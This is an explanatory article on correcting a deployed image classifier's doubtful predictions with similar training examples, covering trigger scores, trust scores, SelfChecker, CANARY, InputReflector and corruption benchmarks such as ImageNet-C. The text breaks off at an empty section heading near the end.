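# Correcting a deployed classifier's uncertain predictions with similar training examples

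## What does it mean to correct a classifier with its own training examples?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "truck", "frog" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from a training set of images with known labels. In use, a classifier receives photographs that are out of focus, grainy, foggy or badly lit, and it makes more mistakes on them than on clean images. The usual remedy is to retrain the network. Another family of methods leaves the network unchanged. When a prediction looks doubtful, these methods find the training images most similar to the new image and use their labels to keep or replace the prediction.

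### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

The *base classifier* is the trained network in use. It computes one score per class for each image, then rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the prediction. For a blurred delivery van, the classifier might give 0.48 to "truck", 0.41 to "car" and the remaining 0.11 to the other classes. These numbers are unreliable as probabilities, so "truck" may not have a 48% chance of being right.

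Just before the network computes the class scores, the image exists inside it as a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list is its *embedding*. Training tends to give images of one class similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings works as a rough measure of likeness. Distance between raw pixels does much worse: shift a photograph sideways by a few pixels and a great many pixel values change, though the picture shows the same thing. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the usual distance is

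$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2 ,$$

the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists.

The *nearest neighbours* of an image are the k stored training examples whose embeddings are closest to its own. The classic way to use them is to take a vote and predict their majority label. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule back to 1951. If the five neighbours of the blurred van are labelled car, car, truck, car and truck, the vote gives "car". The vote needs no training, so any learning happens in the embedding. In 2007 Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network specifically to make neighbour votes on its embeddings accurate, and in 2018 Papernot and McDaniel took neighbours from every hidden layer of a network that was already trained.

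Rudin and colleagues also warn that finding the neighbours can take a great many distance computations, and that the nearest examples may represent their class poorly. Correction carries a further risk because the embedding usually comes from the same network that produced the doubtful prediction. A blur that pushes the prediction towards the wrong class may also push the embedding towards the wrong neighbours.

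### The four steps

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but they share a skeleton of trigger, retrieval, decision and acceptance check.

The *trigger* is the rule for choosing which predictions to re-examine. A simple trigger flags every image whose top score is below some threshold. A threshold of 0.6, for example, would flag the van. Without a trigger, the method would re-examine every prediction, including the large majority that a good classifier gets right.

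*Retrieval* then finds the flagged image's nearest neighbours in the *example store*, which holds the labelled examples, usually training images, that the operator keeps after deployment. The *decision* step uses the neighbours' labels to propose a label for the flagged image. It may choose the most common label, give closer neighbours more weight, or copy the label of the closest image. If the proposed label matches the base classifier's answer, the prediction stays the same.

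If the neighbours' vote differs from the network's prediction, an *acceptance check* determines whether the new label is good enough to replace the old one. The check might require that four out of five neighbours agree, or that they all lie within a certain distance. With only three votes, "car" would fail the first test, and the van would keep the label "truck". Only a label that passes becomes a *correction*. A designer can also omit the check, in which case every differing vote replaces the network's label.

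The correction does not change the classifier's weights, so predictions that the trigger does not flag stay exactly the same. This is hard to guarantee with any method that alters the network.

### Case-based reasoning

Solving a new problem by looking up an old one long predates deep learning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, so he uses the same diagnosis and treatment. They describe a four-step cycle: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails, and retain the experience for next time.

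The retrieval step of case-based reasoning carries over directly, and reuse becomes the decision step in a simple form. Aamodt and Plaza call copying the class of a retrieved case "a trivial type of reuse" because it ignores the differences between the retrieved case and the new one. A fuller system would adapt the old solution to those differences. They also would not consider a list of feature values with a class label a typical case. They call methods built on such records instance-based reasoning, and note that these methods need a relatively large number of examples to make up for the missing background knowledge. A training set of 50,000 labelled images fits that description well.

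The two schemes differ at the revision step. For Aamodt and Plaza, revising means trying the solution in the real world or asking a teacher. This usually happens outside the system, and the results of a medical treatment may take months to appear. A classifier that has to label an image right away gets no such feedback, so its acceptance check can only estimate, from data it already has, whether the new label is likely to be right. The lack of feedback also makes retention risky. Aamodt and Plaza allow a system to store a case before anyone has evaluated it, provided it marks the case as unevaluated. A method that added its own corrected images to the example store without such a mark would mix guesses with known labels.

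### Abstaining, retraining and editing weights

The simplest alternative to correcting a doubtful prediction is to withhold it and pass the image to a person. This cannot turn a right prediction into a wrong one, but it requires someone to be available, and it wastes that person's time whenever the withheld prediction was right.

Retraining tries to fix the cause of the errors. Developers can alter the training images in advance to prepare the network for poor conditions, an approach still under active study in work such as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). Or they can wait for failures and train the network further on those, which is called fine-tuning, but this can reduce accuracy on other images. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) took a small network that was right on 93.6 per cent of ordinary photographs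 from nine classes but on only 18.6 per cent of 752 unusually hard ones. Fine-tuning until it got all 752 right lowered its accuracy on the ordinary photographs by between 13 and 15 points. A cautious variant that stopped early lost no accuracy on the ordinary photographs but barely changed accuracy on the hard ones. Their own method, which computes the smallest sufficient change to a single layer, corrected all 752 and lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by 5.3 points when applied to the most favourable layer.

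Other researchers edit selected weights directly. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a method that finds the final-layer weights most responsible for a given mistake and searches for better values, scoring each candidate partly on the correct predictions it preserves. Arachne reduced one classifier's most frequent type of error by 27.5 per cent. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair of a car-image classifier at Fujitsu, where the researchers tried 66 settings, looking for one that broke no correct predictions. When they required that none be broken in either the training or the test data, the number of mistakes fixed dropped to almost none, "e.g., 0 or 1".

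That is one company's case study with a manual search over settings, but a wider comparison is consistent with it. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods under one set-up and found none that was best at fixing errors while also raising accuracy and not harming fairness, robustness or previously correct predictions.

*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) freezes the network and attaches a small extra network that adjusts the internal signals of the stage where failures arise. Correction from an example store changes neither the network nor its internal signals. Sotoudeh and Thakur object to retraining partly because the original data may be private, subject to deletion rules or lost. The same objection applies to an example store made of training images.

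### Benchmarks of distorted images

To test whether any of this helps, researchers need distorted images whose true labels they know. The standard source is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It was built by algorithmically applying 15 kinds of distortion to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The distortions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so there are 75 distorted versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnails in ten classes.

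Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would let the hard distortions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet from 2012. For classifier f and distortion c, with E the error rate at severity s,

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

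The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 distortions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7. Its error rate on clean images was about 45 per cent lower than AlexNet's (23.9 against 43.5 per cent), so it lost nearly half of that relative advantage on the distorted images. The score can exceed 100 because it is a ratio. *AR2* (2025), which presents a repair method for corrupted images, reports 166 for plain fine-tuning on one kind of noise in CIFAR-10-C.

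The benchmark is still useful for testing newer networks. *SwordBench* (2026) finds that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, noticeably loses accuracy from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and severity 4 under shot noise.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable, however, so a three-point gain on CIFAR-10-C can mean quite different things. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in using only severity 5, while SwordBench excludes it as too drastic a change to the images. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) drops the division by AlexNet's error and averages plain accuracy over 19 distortions and all severities.

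Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's distortions, since doing so makes a network look more robust than it is, and they supply four extra distortions for tuning. A correction method involves no training run, but someone must still choose its threshold, value of k and store of training examples. Choosing any of these by looking at the test distortions would also make the method look more robust than it is.

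### Repaired and broken predictions

A single accuracy figure hides what a correction did to individual images. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, sort images by whether the answer was right before and after a change to the network, and the same bookkeeping works when only the output changes. A *repaired* prediction was wrong and becomes right. A *broken* prediction was right and becomes wrong. With R repaired and B broken predictions among N images in total,

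$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{R-B}{N}.$$

In an invented example, a classifier labels 10,000 distorted images and the trigger flags 2,000 of them, 1,000 of which have the wrong label. The correction fixes 400 of those wrong labels but also changes 150 correct labels to wrong ones.

| The 2,000 flagged images (invented) | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 400 (repaired) | 600 |
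| Right before | 850 | 150 (broken) |

The gain is 250 images out of 10,000, or 2.5 percentage points. Some of the 600 may have gone from one wrong label to another. The formula doesn't count these changes, though in practice mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit may be worse than mistaking it for a yield sign. The table also shows that even a perfect correction could gain at most 10 points, by fixing all 1,000 flagged errors, because errors the trigger missed would remain.

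Whether 2.5 points is a good result depends on what the user requires. Nakagawa et al. report that some users only require that overall accuracy not fall, while others require that no previously right answer become wrong. The invented correction meets the first requirement but not the second, because it makes 150 previously right answers wrong. You et al. measure this damage separately, as the share of previously right answers that are now wrong, so that it isn't masked by a large number of repairs.

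Whether the correction helps also depends on the trigger. Here the correction repairs 40 per cent of the flagged errors and breaks 15 per cent of the flagged right answers. If those rates stay fixed as the share of errors among the flagged images, w, shrinks, repairs and breakages cancel when 0.40w = 0.15(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.27. Below that share, the same store and vote make the classifier worse. This could easily happen when a trigger set for heavy fog is used on clean images, where there are fewer errors to find.

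## Which predictions should get a second look?

A trigger has to pick out doubtful predictions without knowing which ones are wrong. It scores every prediction and flags those whose scores cross a threshold. The score can come from the class probabilities, from distances to stored training images, or from the inner layers of the network. Class probabilities require no extra computation, and more elaborate scores have not reliably outperformed them.

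### Confidence, margin and entropy

The simplest score is the largest class probability. Researchers call it *maximum softmax probability*, after the function that turns class scores into probabilities, or just confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat it as the standard baseline for detecting errors. The *margin* is the lead of the most probable class over the second. *Entropy* measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. It is zero when one class has everything, and it reaches its maximum, ln C for C classes, when all are equal. With the probabilities sorted so that p₍₁₎ is the largest,

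$$\text{confidence}=p_{(1)},\qquad \text{margin}=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)},\qquad H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c .$$

Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives the blurred van probabilities of 0.48 for "truck", 0.41 for "car" and 0.11 for "bus". The confidence is 0.48 and the margin is 0.07. The entropy is 0.352 + 0.366 + 0.243 = 0.961, out of a maximum of 1.099. Another image, with probabilities 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, has the same confidence but a margin of 0.22 and an entropy of 1.053. The van is therefore the more doubtful prediction by margin but the less doubtful by entropy. The margin is arguably the better guide for correction, since a few neighbours might be enough to decide between two close classes.

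All three scores fail when the network gives a high probability to a wrong answer, which happens often. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16, a standard network, on CIFAR-10. Of its wrong predictions, 75 per cent had a confidence above 0.7 and 63 per cent had a confidence above 0.8, so a trigger that flags predictions with confidence below 0.7 would have missed three out of four errors.

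Calibration does not solve this. It rescales the probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. But *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) points out that such methods typically leave the ranking of predictions unchanged, at least with two classes. In that case, flagging the 1,000 least confident images selects the same 1,000 before and after calibration.

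### AUROC

A good trigger score, then, ranks wrong predictions below right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right predictions that score above a threshold against the share of wrong predictions that do, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative one has 0.5.

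Suppose a classifier makes three correct predictions with confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and two wrong ones with confidences 0.70 and 0.48. There are six ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, all except 0.55 and 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it useful for comparing networks but less useful for predicting what a trigger will do. With the same AUROC, a trigger may flag mostly wrong predictions in thick fog, where errors are common, but mostly correct ones on a clear day.

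### Distance to the training data

Jiang and colleagues proposed to judge a prediction by the labelled examples around it. Their *trust score* compares two distances, one to the nearest example of the predicted class and one to the nearest example of any other class. If h(x) is the predicted class and H_c the retained examples of class c, the score is

$$\xi(h,x)=\frac{\min_{c\neq h(x)} d(x,H_c)}{d(x,H_{h(x)})}.$$

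If the van's embedding lies 10 units from the nearest truck, 8 from the nearest car and 15 from the nearest bus, the trust score for "truck" is 8/10 = 0.8. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

The method first discards a fraction of each class's examples, those farthest from their tenth nearest neighbour in the class. Otherwise a single odd or mislabelled truck could make the whole class look close. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about how the classes are laid out, a low trust score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. But a classifier can agree with the best possible one and still be wrong. If a blur leaves too little detail to tell a van from a truck, even the best possible classifier will often err, and the trust score gives no warning.

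The trust score picked out errors better than confidence did on five small benchmark datasets, for neural networks and two other kinds of classifier. But the researchers report little or no improvement on the image sets with ten classes, including CIFAR-10, and call their result on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, "essentially a negative result". In a test on handwritten digits, the benefit shrank as the network became more accurate.

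A trust score below 1 means that the nearest retained example has a different label from the one the classifier predicted. If the correction method flags these predictions and then copies the nearest example's label, it will overturn every prediction it flags, because both steps use the same measurement. Other methods use distances differently. InputReflector sets two distance thresholds, and conformal prediction computes a score called credibility from how typical the input looks compared with labelled examples.

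### SelfChecker

A network computes its answer in a series of layers, and the embedding used so far comes from near the end. Earlier layers sometimes contain better evidence. Kaya and colleagues found that a network can reach the right class at an inner layer and still output the wrong one. Xiao and colleagues built on this finding and give the example of a handwritten 6 that a small network labels "1". The image's features resemble those of a 1 in the first layer but those of a 6 in the second and third.

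Their system, SelfChecker, turns this into a trigger. It first runs the training images through the finished network and records the output of every layer. For each layer and each class, it then estimates how densely the training images of that class fill the space of possible outputs. It does so by kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve K of width h around each of the m recorded outputs and adds the curves up:

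$$f(v)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{v-v_i}{h}\right).$$

At each layer, SelfChecker evaluates these densities for a new image and infers the class with the highest density. For the 6 in the example, the inferred classes are 1, 6 and 6, in layer order.

SelfChecker does not count every layer, because some are misleading. For each class the network might predict, it tries every combination of layers on a validation set (labelled images held out from training) and keeps the one that best balances caught errors against false alarms. A network with 20 layers has more than a million combinations. When VGG-16 classified pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, the chosen layers caught 51 per cent of its errors, compared with 45 per cent for random layers and 33 per cent for all the layers.

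In use, SelfChecker looks up the layers chosen for the predicted class. If most of their inferred classes differ from the prediction, it provisionally raises an alarm. It then uses a second selection of layers to produce an alternative label, called advice. Each candidate class is scored by the share of these layers that infer it, multiplied by a weight that reflects how often the network mistook that class for the predicted one on the validation images. A handwritten 1 is often misread as a 7 but rarely as a 2, so class 1 gets more weight when the network has predicted 7 than when it has predicted 2. If the advice matches the original prediction, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. The same check can also raise an alarm when the first count did not.

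Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of small networks and image datasets. On average, it raised an alarm on 60.56 per cent of wrong predictions and 2.04 per cent of correct ones. The share of errors caught ranged from 42 per cent on one Fashion-MNIST network to 84 per cent on a CIFAR-100 network, where false alarms also rose to nearly 7 per cent. DISSECTOR, a rival method that trains extra classifiers on the inner layers, caught about as many errors (60.13 per cent) but raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of correct predictions (the average of its ten published rates).

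The advice worked much less well than the alarms. Adopting it raised accuracy by about 0.14 points on the ten-class datasets and lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. In the published counts for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, SelfChecker raised 2,468 correct alarms and 493 false ones. An alarm always comes with a different label, so adopting the advice after a false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 0.67 points, or 67 images in 10,000, so the advice must have corrected about 426 errors, 17 per cent of those the alarms had caught. The same calculation for Fashion-MNIST gives about 97 corrections out of 376. The researchers attribute the poor result on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes and its shortage of validation images, with only 100 per class.

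So a system can be good at noticing errors and still poor at fixing them. SelfChecker also assumes that new images resemble the training and validation images, and distortion makes them less similar. The researchers report that it performed about as well in a preliminary experiment with slight random noise added to the test images, but they give no figures.

### Error detection on distorted images

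Shin and Kim ran a much broader test, comparing 20 error detectors on five ImageNet classifiers. They used all 75 versions of ImageNet-C, along with ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of familiar objects.

Plain confidence still worked fairly well on artificially distorted images. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, its AUROC was 0.878 on clean images and between 0.853 and 0.860 on the four groups of distortions. For the older ResNet-50, it fell from 0.876 on clean images to 0.828 on blurred ones. Plain confidence did much worse on the hard natural photographs in ImageNet-A, where its AUROC was 0.684 for ViT-B/16 and 0.554, close to guessing, for ResNet-50.

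Distance-based scores mostly did worse. The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet-C's blurred images for confidence, the trust score, Deep kNN (the distance to the nearest training images of any class) and CANARY, Shin and Kim's method. Swin-B is another transformer.

| Network | Confidence | Trust score | Deep kNN | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.853 | 0.826 | 0.477 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.828 | 0.768 | 0.623 | 0.830 |
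| Swin-B | 0.839 | 0.826 | 0.758 | 0.846 |

Deep kNN did slightly worse than chance on ViT-B/16. It was designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and an image can be unlike the training data and still get the right label. The trust score did well in some cases, such as weather distortions on Swin-B, where it reached 0.831 against 0.820 for confidence. But its results varied too much from one network to another to be relied on in advance.

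Shin and Kim's explanation is that training arranges the embedding to separate the classes, and the class probabilities already reflect that arrangement. A distance measured in the same embedding therefore repeats much of the information in the confidence score. To try to isolate the remaining information, CANARY removes the 512 directions along which the embeddings of correctly classified training images vary most, then measures how far the rest of the embedding lies from stored examples of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the confidence to percentiles and combines them, with 70 to 95 per cent of the weight on confidence.

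Combining CANARY with confidence was at least as good as confidence alone in 379 of 385 pairings of a network with a test condition, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were also small, ranging on ImageNet-C from 0.0002 for ViT-B/16 under noise to about 0.01 for Swin-B under digital distortions. CANARY is therefore a safe addition where an example store already exists, but not a replacement for confidence.

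In systems that answer questions about images, confidence can lose more of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 under the most severe Gaussian noise. The 95 per cent interval for the noisy figure, 0.549 to 0.628, is only just above the range expected from chance. The noise turned 168 right answers into wrong ones, and on those the model preferred its wrong choice to the correct option by an average margin of 0.258. The result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because an option letter means something different in every question, while a classifier's label,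 such as "truck", has a fixed meaning.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports AUROC values of up to 0.99 for internal token probabilities, over 3,800 predictions by two small models on photographs with six kinds of degradation. On severely underexposed photographs, however, accuracy collapsed without a matching drop in the probabilities. The paper recommends checking image quality separately before the model runs. This seems sensible for correction, because a test of brightness or sharpness does not depend on the network that made the mistake.

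### Why confident mistakes get through

Suppose the blur moves the van's embedding into the middle of the trucks. The classifier then gives "truck" a probability of 0.97, with a wide margin and low entropy. The nearest truck is much closer than the nearest car, so the trust score is also high. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect failures where the input looks typical of the wrong class. No trigger fires, so the retrieval, vote and acceptance check never run.

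Flagging the image anyway would not help much, because its nearest neighbours are trucks and would support the wrong label. Only evidence from outside the final embedding could reveal the error, such as an earlier layer that still indicates "car". Even with such evidence, SelfChecker missed about 40 per cent of errors on average.

### Where to set the threshold

A stricter threshold for flagging predictions misses more errors, while a looser one flags more right answers, which correction may then make wrong. Extending the invented example of 10,000 distorted images shows this trade-off. Correction still fixes 40 per cent of flagged errors and makes 15 per cent of flagged right answers wrong. In this version, the classifier makes 2,100 errors in all.

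| Flag if confidence is below | Images flagged | Errors missed | Repaired | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 240 | 60 | +180 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 400 | 150 | +250 |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 800 | 520 | 255 | +265 |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 600 | 600 | 375 | +225 |
| (flag everything) | 10,000 | 0 | 840 | 1,185 | −345 |

A threshold of 0.7 gives the best accuracy, but moving there from 0.6 breaks 105 more right answers for a net gain of 15. A user who minds broken answers more than missed repairs would stop at 0.6 or even 0.5. Loosening the threshold improves accuracy only while more than about 27 per cent of the *newly* flagged images are wrong, the break-even share worked out earlier. The share among all flagged images is misleading because it is still 37.5 per cent at 0.8, although only 20 per cent of the last thousand flagged are wrong.

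SelfChecker's final check of its alarms has the same tradeoff on real data. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, it cut false alarms from 930 to 493 but raised missed errors from 477 to 580.

Whether being selective helps depends on how often the intervention does harm. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this for other remedies, such as averaging the predictions for an image and its mirror image. Its controller, PORTAL, obtains true labels for a few images in each batch and uses them to choose between the unchanged network and the alternatives. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, always applying one such remedy lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. Applying it only when it made fewer errors than the unchanged network on three labelled images per batch raised accuracy by 2.26 points. Applying it to randomly chosen batches at the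 same rate still lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from choosing the right batches.

On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the remedy tested usually helped, and always applying it gained 1.41 points, while applying it selectively gained 0.59. In another set-up, which reserved three labels per batch for the choice, the controller kept 73 per cent of the available gain.

Zhang and colleagues had some true labels, but a trigger normally has none. An operator could get some by having a person label a small random sample of the flagged images. If the share of errors in the sample falls below break-even, as it might when the fog lifts, the operator can tighten the threshold or switch the correction off.

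## Can a distorted image be replaced by the training image it most resembles?

SelfChecker detected errors much better than it corrected them. Six of its seven authors later built InputReflector, which checks the image rather than the prediction. If an image looks distorted, InputReflector gives it the label of the most similar training image. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested it on more kinds of distortion, and some of its figures differ from those in the first paper.

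The researchers call the method "input reflection". The published algorithm finds the training image closest to the blurred one and returns its label. It does not run the classifier again on the clean image, although the name suggests that it does. The method is therefore a nearest-neighbour correction with k = 1. It has no acceptance check, so it always uses the closest image's label.

### Training embeddings by comparison

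InputReflector adds two networks to the base classifier, one for the trigger and one for retrieval. Each consists of the base classifier's feature layers with a few new layers on top, and turns an image into an embedding. Building these networks requires access to the base classifier's inner layers, although the researchers describe the classifier as a black box.

Both networks learn from variants of the *triplet loss*. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. This one compares an anchor image a with a positive image p of the same class and a negative image n of another class:

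$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\bigl(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\alpha,\;0\bigr).$$

Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a car, a photograph of another car is 4 units away, a photograph of a truck is 5 units away, and the margin α is 2. The loss is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. It reaches zero once the truck photograph is at least 2 units farther from the anchor than the other car photograph.

### Two distance thresholds

The trigger is a *Siamese network*, in which identical copies process several images so that their embeddings are comparable. Its training data are normal images, blurred copies and extremely blurred copies. Among images of one class, let f_n be the distance between two normal images, f_b the distance from a normal image to a blurred one, and f_v the distance from a normal image to an extremely blurred one. The loss is

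$$L=\max(f_n-f_b+m_1,0)+\max(f_b-f_n-m_2,0)+\max(f_n-f_v+m_2,0).$$

The default margins in the 2022 version are m₁ = 0.5 and m₂ = 1.0. If two normal cars are 0.3 apart, the first term is zero when the blurred car is at least 0.8 away, and the second when it is at most 1.3 away. The third is zero when the extremely blurred car is at least 1.3 away. Training is thus designed to put moderately blurred images in a separate band between normal images and illegible ones.

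In use, the system measures the distance from a new image x to its closest training image and compares it with two thresholds:

$$D(x)=\min_{x_t} f(x,x_t),\qquad
\begin{cases}
D(x)<K_{\text{in}} & \text{normal}\\
K_{\text{in}}\le D(x)\le K_{\text{out}} & \text{distorted}\\
D(x)>K_{\text{out}} & \text{out-of-distribution.}
\end{cases}$$

The researchers choose both thresholds from the distances between validation images and their closest training images. A normal image keeps the base classifier's answer, and a distorted one goes to the second network. An out-of-distribution input raises an alarm so that a person can look at it. These inputs include images from an unrelated dataset and images of known classes distorted so much that people cannot recognise them.

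This trigger doesn't use the class probabilities, so it can flag the confidently mislabelled van that can't be caught using confidence, margin or entropy. But it can also flag a blurred truck that the classifier labelled correctly, and the second network may then change that label to a wrong one.

### Finding the closest training image

The second network only has to bring images of the same class together and keep different classes apart. It uses a design that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond triplet loss*, developed for recognising the same person on different cameras. They objected that the triplet loss concentrates on getting the order of distances right on the training set. Their *quadruplet network* adds a fourth image and a second condition:

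$$L=\max\bigl(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m_1,0\bigr)+\max\bigl(d(a,p)-d(n_1,n_2)+m_2,0\bigr),\qquad m_1>m_2 .$$

From each batch of training images, InputReflector takes the hardest cases: the image of the anchor's class that is farthest from the anchor, the image of another class that is closest to it, and the closest pair of images, n₁ and n₂, that belong to two different classes other than the anchor's.

In the car example, suppose a truck and a bus lie 3.5 units apart. With m₂ = 1, the second term is 4 − 3.5 + 1 = 1.5. The triplet loss with a car as anchor does not include the distance between the truck and the bus. The extra term pushes them apart and pulls the two cars together, which should leave more space between classes and help a distorted image land on the correct side.

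The base classifier labels the blurred van "truck". With invented thresholds of K_in = 0.6 and K_out = 1.4, the system treats the van as distorted because its closest training image in the Siamese embedding is 0.9 away, between the two thresholds. In the quadruplet embedding, the closest car is 2.1 away, the closest truck 2.6 and the closest bus 4.0, so the system changes the label to "car". It would make the same change if the closest truck were 2.2 away, because the method doesn't consider how much closer the car is.

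With a lighter blur, the Siamese distance might be 0.5, and the van would keep the label "truck" no matter how close it was to the cars in the other embedding. At a distance of 1.7, the system would raise the alarm and propose no label.

### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested three small networks, ConvNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They distorted the test images with blur, brightness, contrast and zoom. In 2022 they added rotation and shear, which slants the image. For comparison, they retrained each base classifier on its original training images plus blurred copies, a simple form of *data augmentation*. They also tested SelfChecker's advice.

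| | 2021, four distortions | 2022, six distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted images recognised as such | 77.19% | 75.53% |
| Mean accuracy, base classifier | 50.08% | 49.31% |
| Mean accuracy, retrained with blur | 84.02% | 79.71% |
| Mean accuracy, InputReflector | 84.63% | 80.09% |

SelfChecker averaged about 54 per cent in 2021, only slightly better than no correction. The accuracies for the four original distortions are the same in both versions, so the lower averages in 2022 come entirely from rotation and shear. InputReflector averaged about 71 per cent on each.

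The trigger separated distorted images from normal ones with a mean AUROC of 0.918 in 2021. Generalized ODIN, a detector of out-of-distribution inputs that works from modified class probabilities, scored 0.750. In 2022 the trigger scored 0.873 and Generalized ODIN 0.706. The trigger's scores differed greatly between datasets. In 2021 it scored 0.991 on MNIST but 0.812 on CIFAR-10, where it would have to flag about 77 per cent of the normal images to catch 95 per cent of the distorted ones.

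The alarm for out-of-distribution inputs was less reliable, with a mean AUROC of 0.805 in 2021. Xiao and colleagues found that a pair of trousers from Fashion-MNIST can look like the digit 1 after a change of contrast. If a system trained on clothing fails to reject a handwritten 1, it may well label the digit "trouser", because the second network always returns the label of a training image.

### Two figures of 77 per cent

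The 2021 version reports that InputReflector recognises 77.19 per cent of distorted images and fixes "77.50% of them". Read literally, that is 77.50 per cent of the recognised images, or 59.8 per cent of all distorted images (0.7719 × 0.7750), which is too few to explain the mean accuracy.

The mean accuracies combine clean and distorted test images. On clean images alone, the base classifiers averaged 92.0 per cent. If the test sets contain equal numbers of clean and distorted images, and InputReflector leaves accuracy on the clean ones unchanged, then

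$$\text{accuracy on distorted images}=2\times\text{mean accuracy}-92.0 .$$

This gives 8.2 per cent for the base classifier and 77.3 per cent for InputReflector. Under the literal reading, InputReflector could label at most 68.0 per cent of the distorted images correctly (59.8 + 8.2), and its mean accuracy would be 80.0 per cent instead of 84.63. The 77.50 per cent therefore looks like the share of *all* distorted images that end up with the right label.

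Another difficulty with that reading is how often the closest training image would have to be right. If the trigger misses 23 per cent of the distorted images, those keep the base classifier's answer, which is nearly always wrong. For overall accuracy to reach 77.3 per cent, the closest training image would have to supply the right label for at least nine in ten of the recognised images. If the base classifier's few right answers are equally common among recognised and missed images, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. InputReflector would then be about as accurate on recognised distorted images as the base classifiers are on clean ones, or more accurate.

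Perhaps the researchers measured recognition and accuracy with different thresholds. The 2022 figures are easier to reconcile. The same calculation gives 6.6 per cent for the base classifier and 68.2 per cent for InputReflector, with 75.53 per cent of distorted images recognised. To reach 68.2 per cent, the second network would need to be right on between 82 and 90 per cent of the recognised images. The 2022 version also replaces the claim about 77.50 per cent with the gain in mean accuracy, 30.78 points.

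### Distorting each image until the classifier fails

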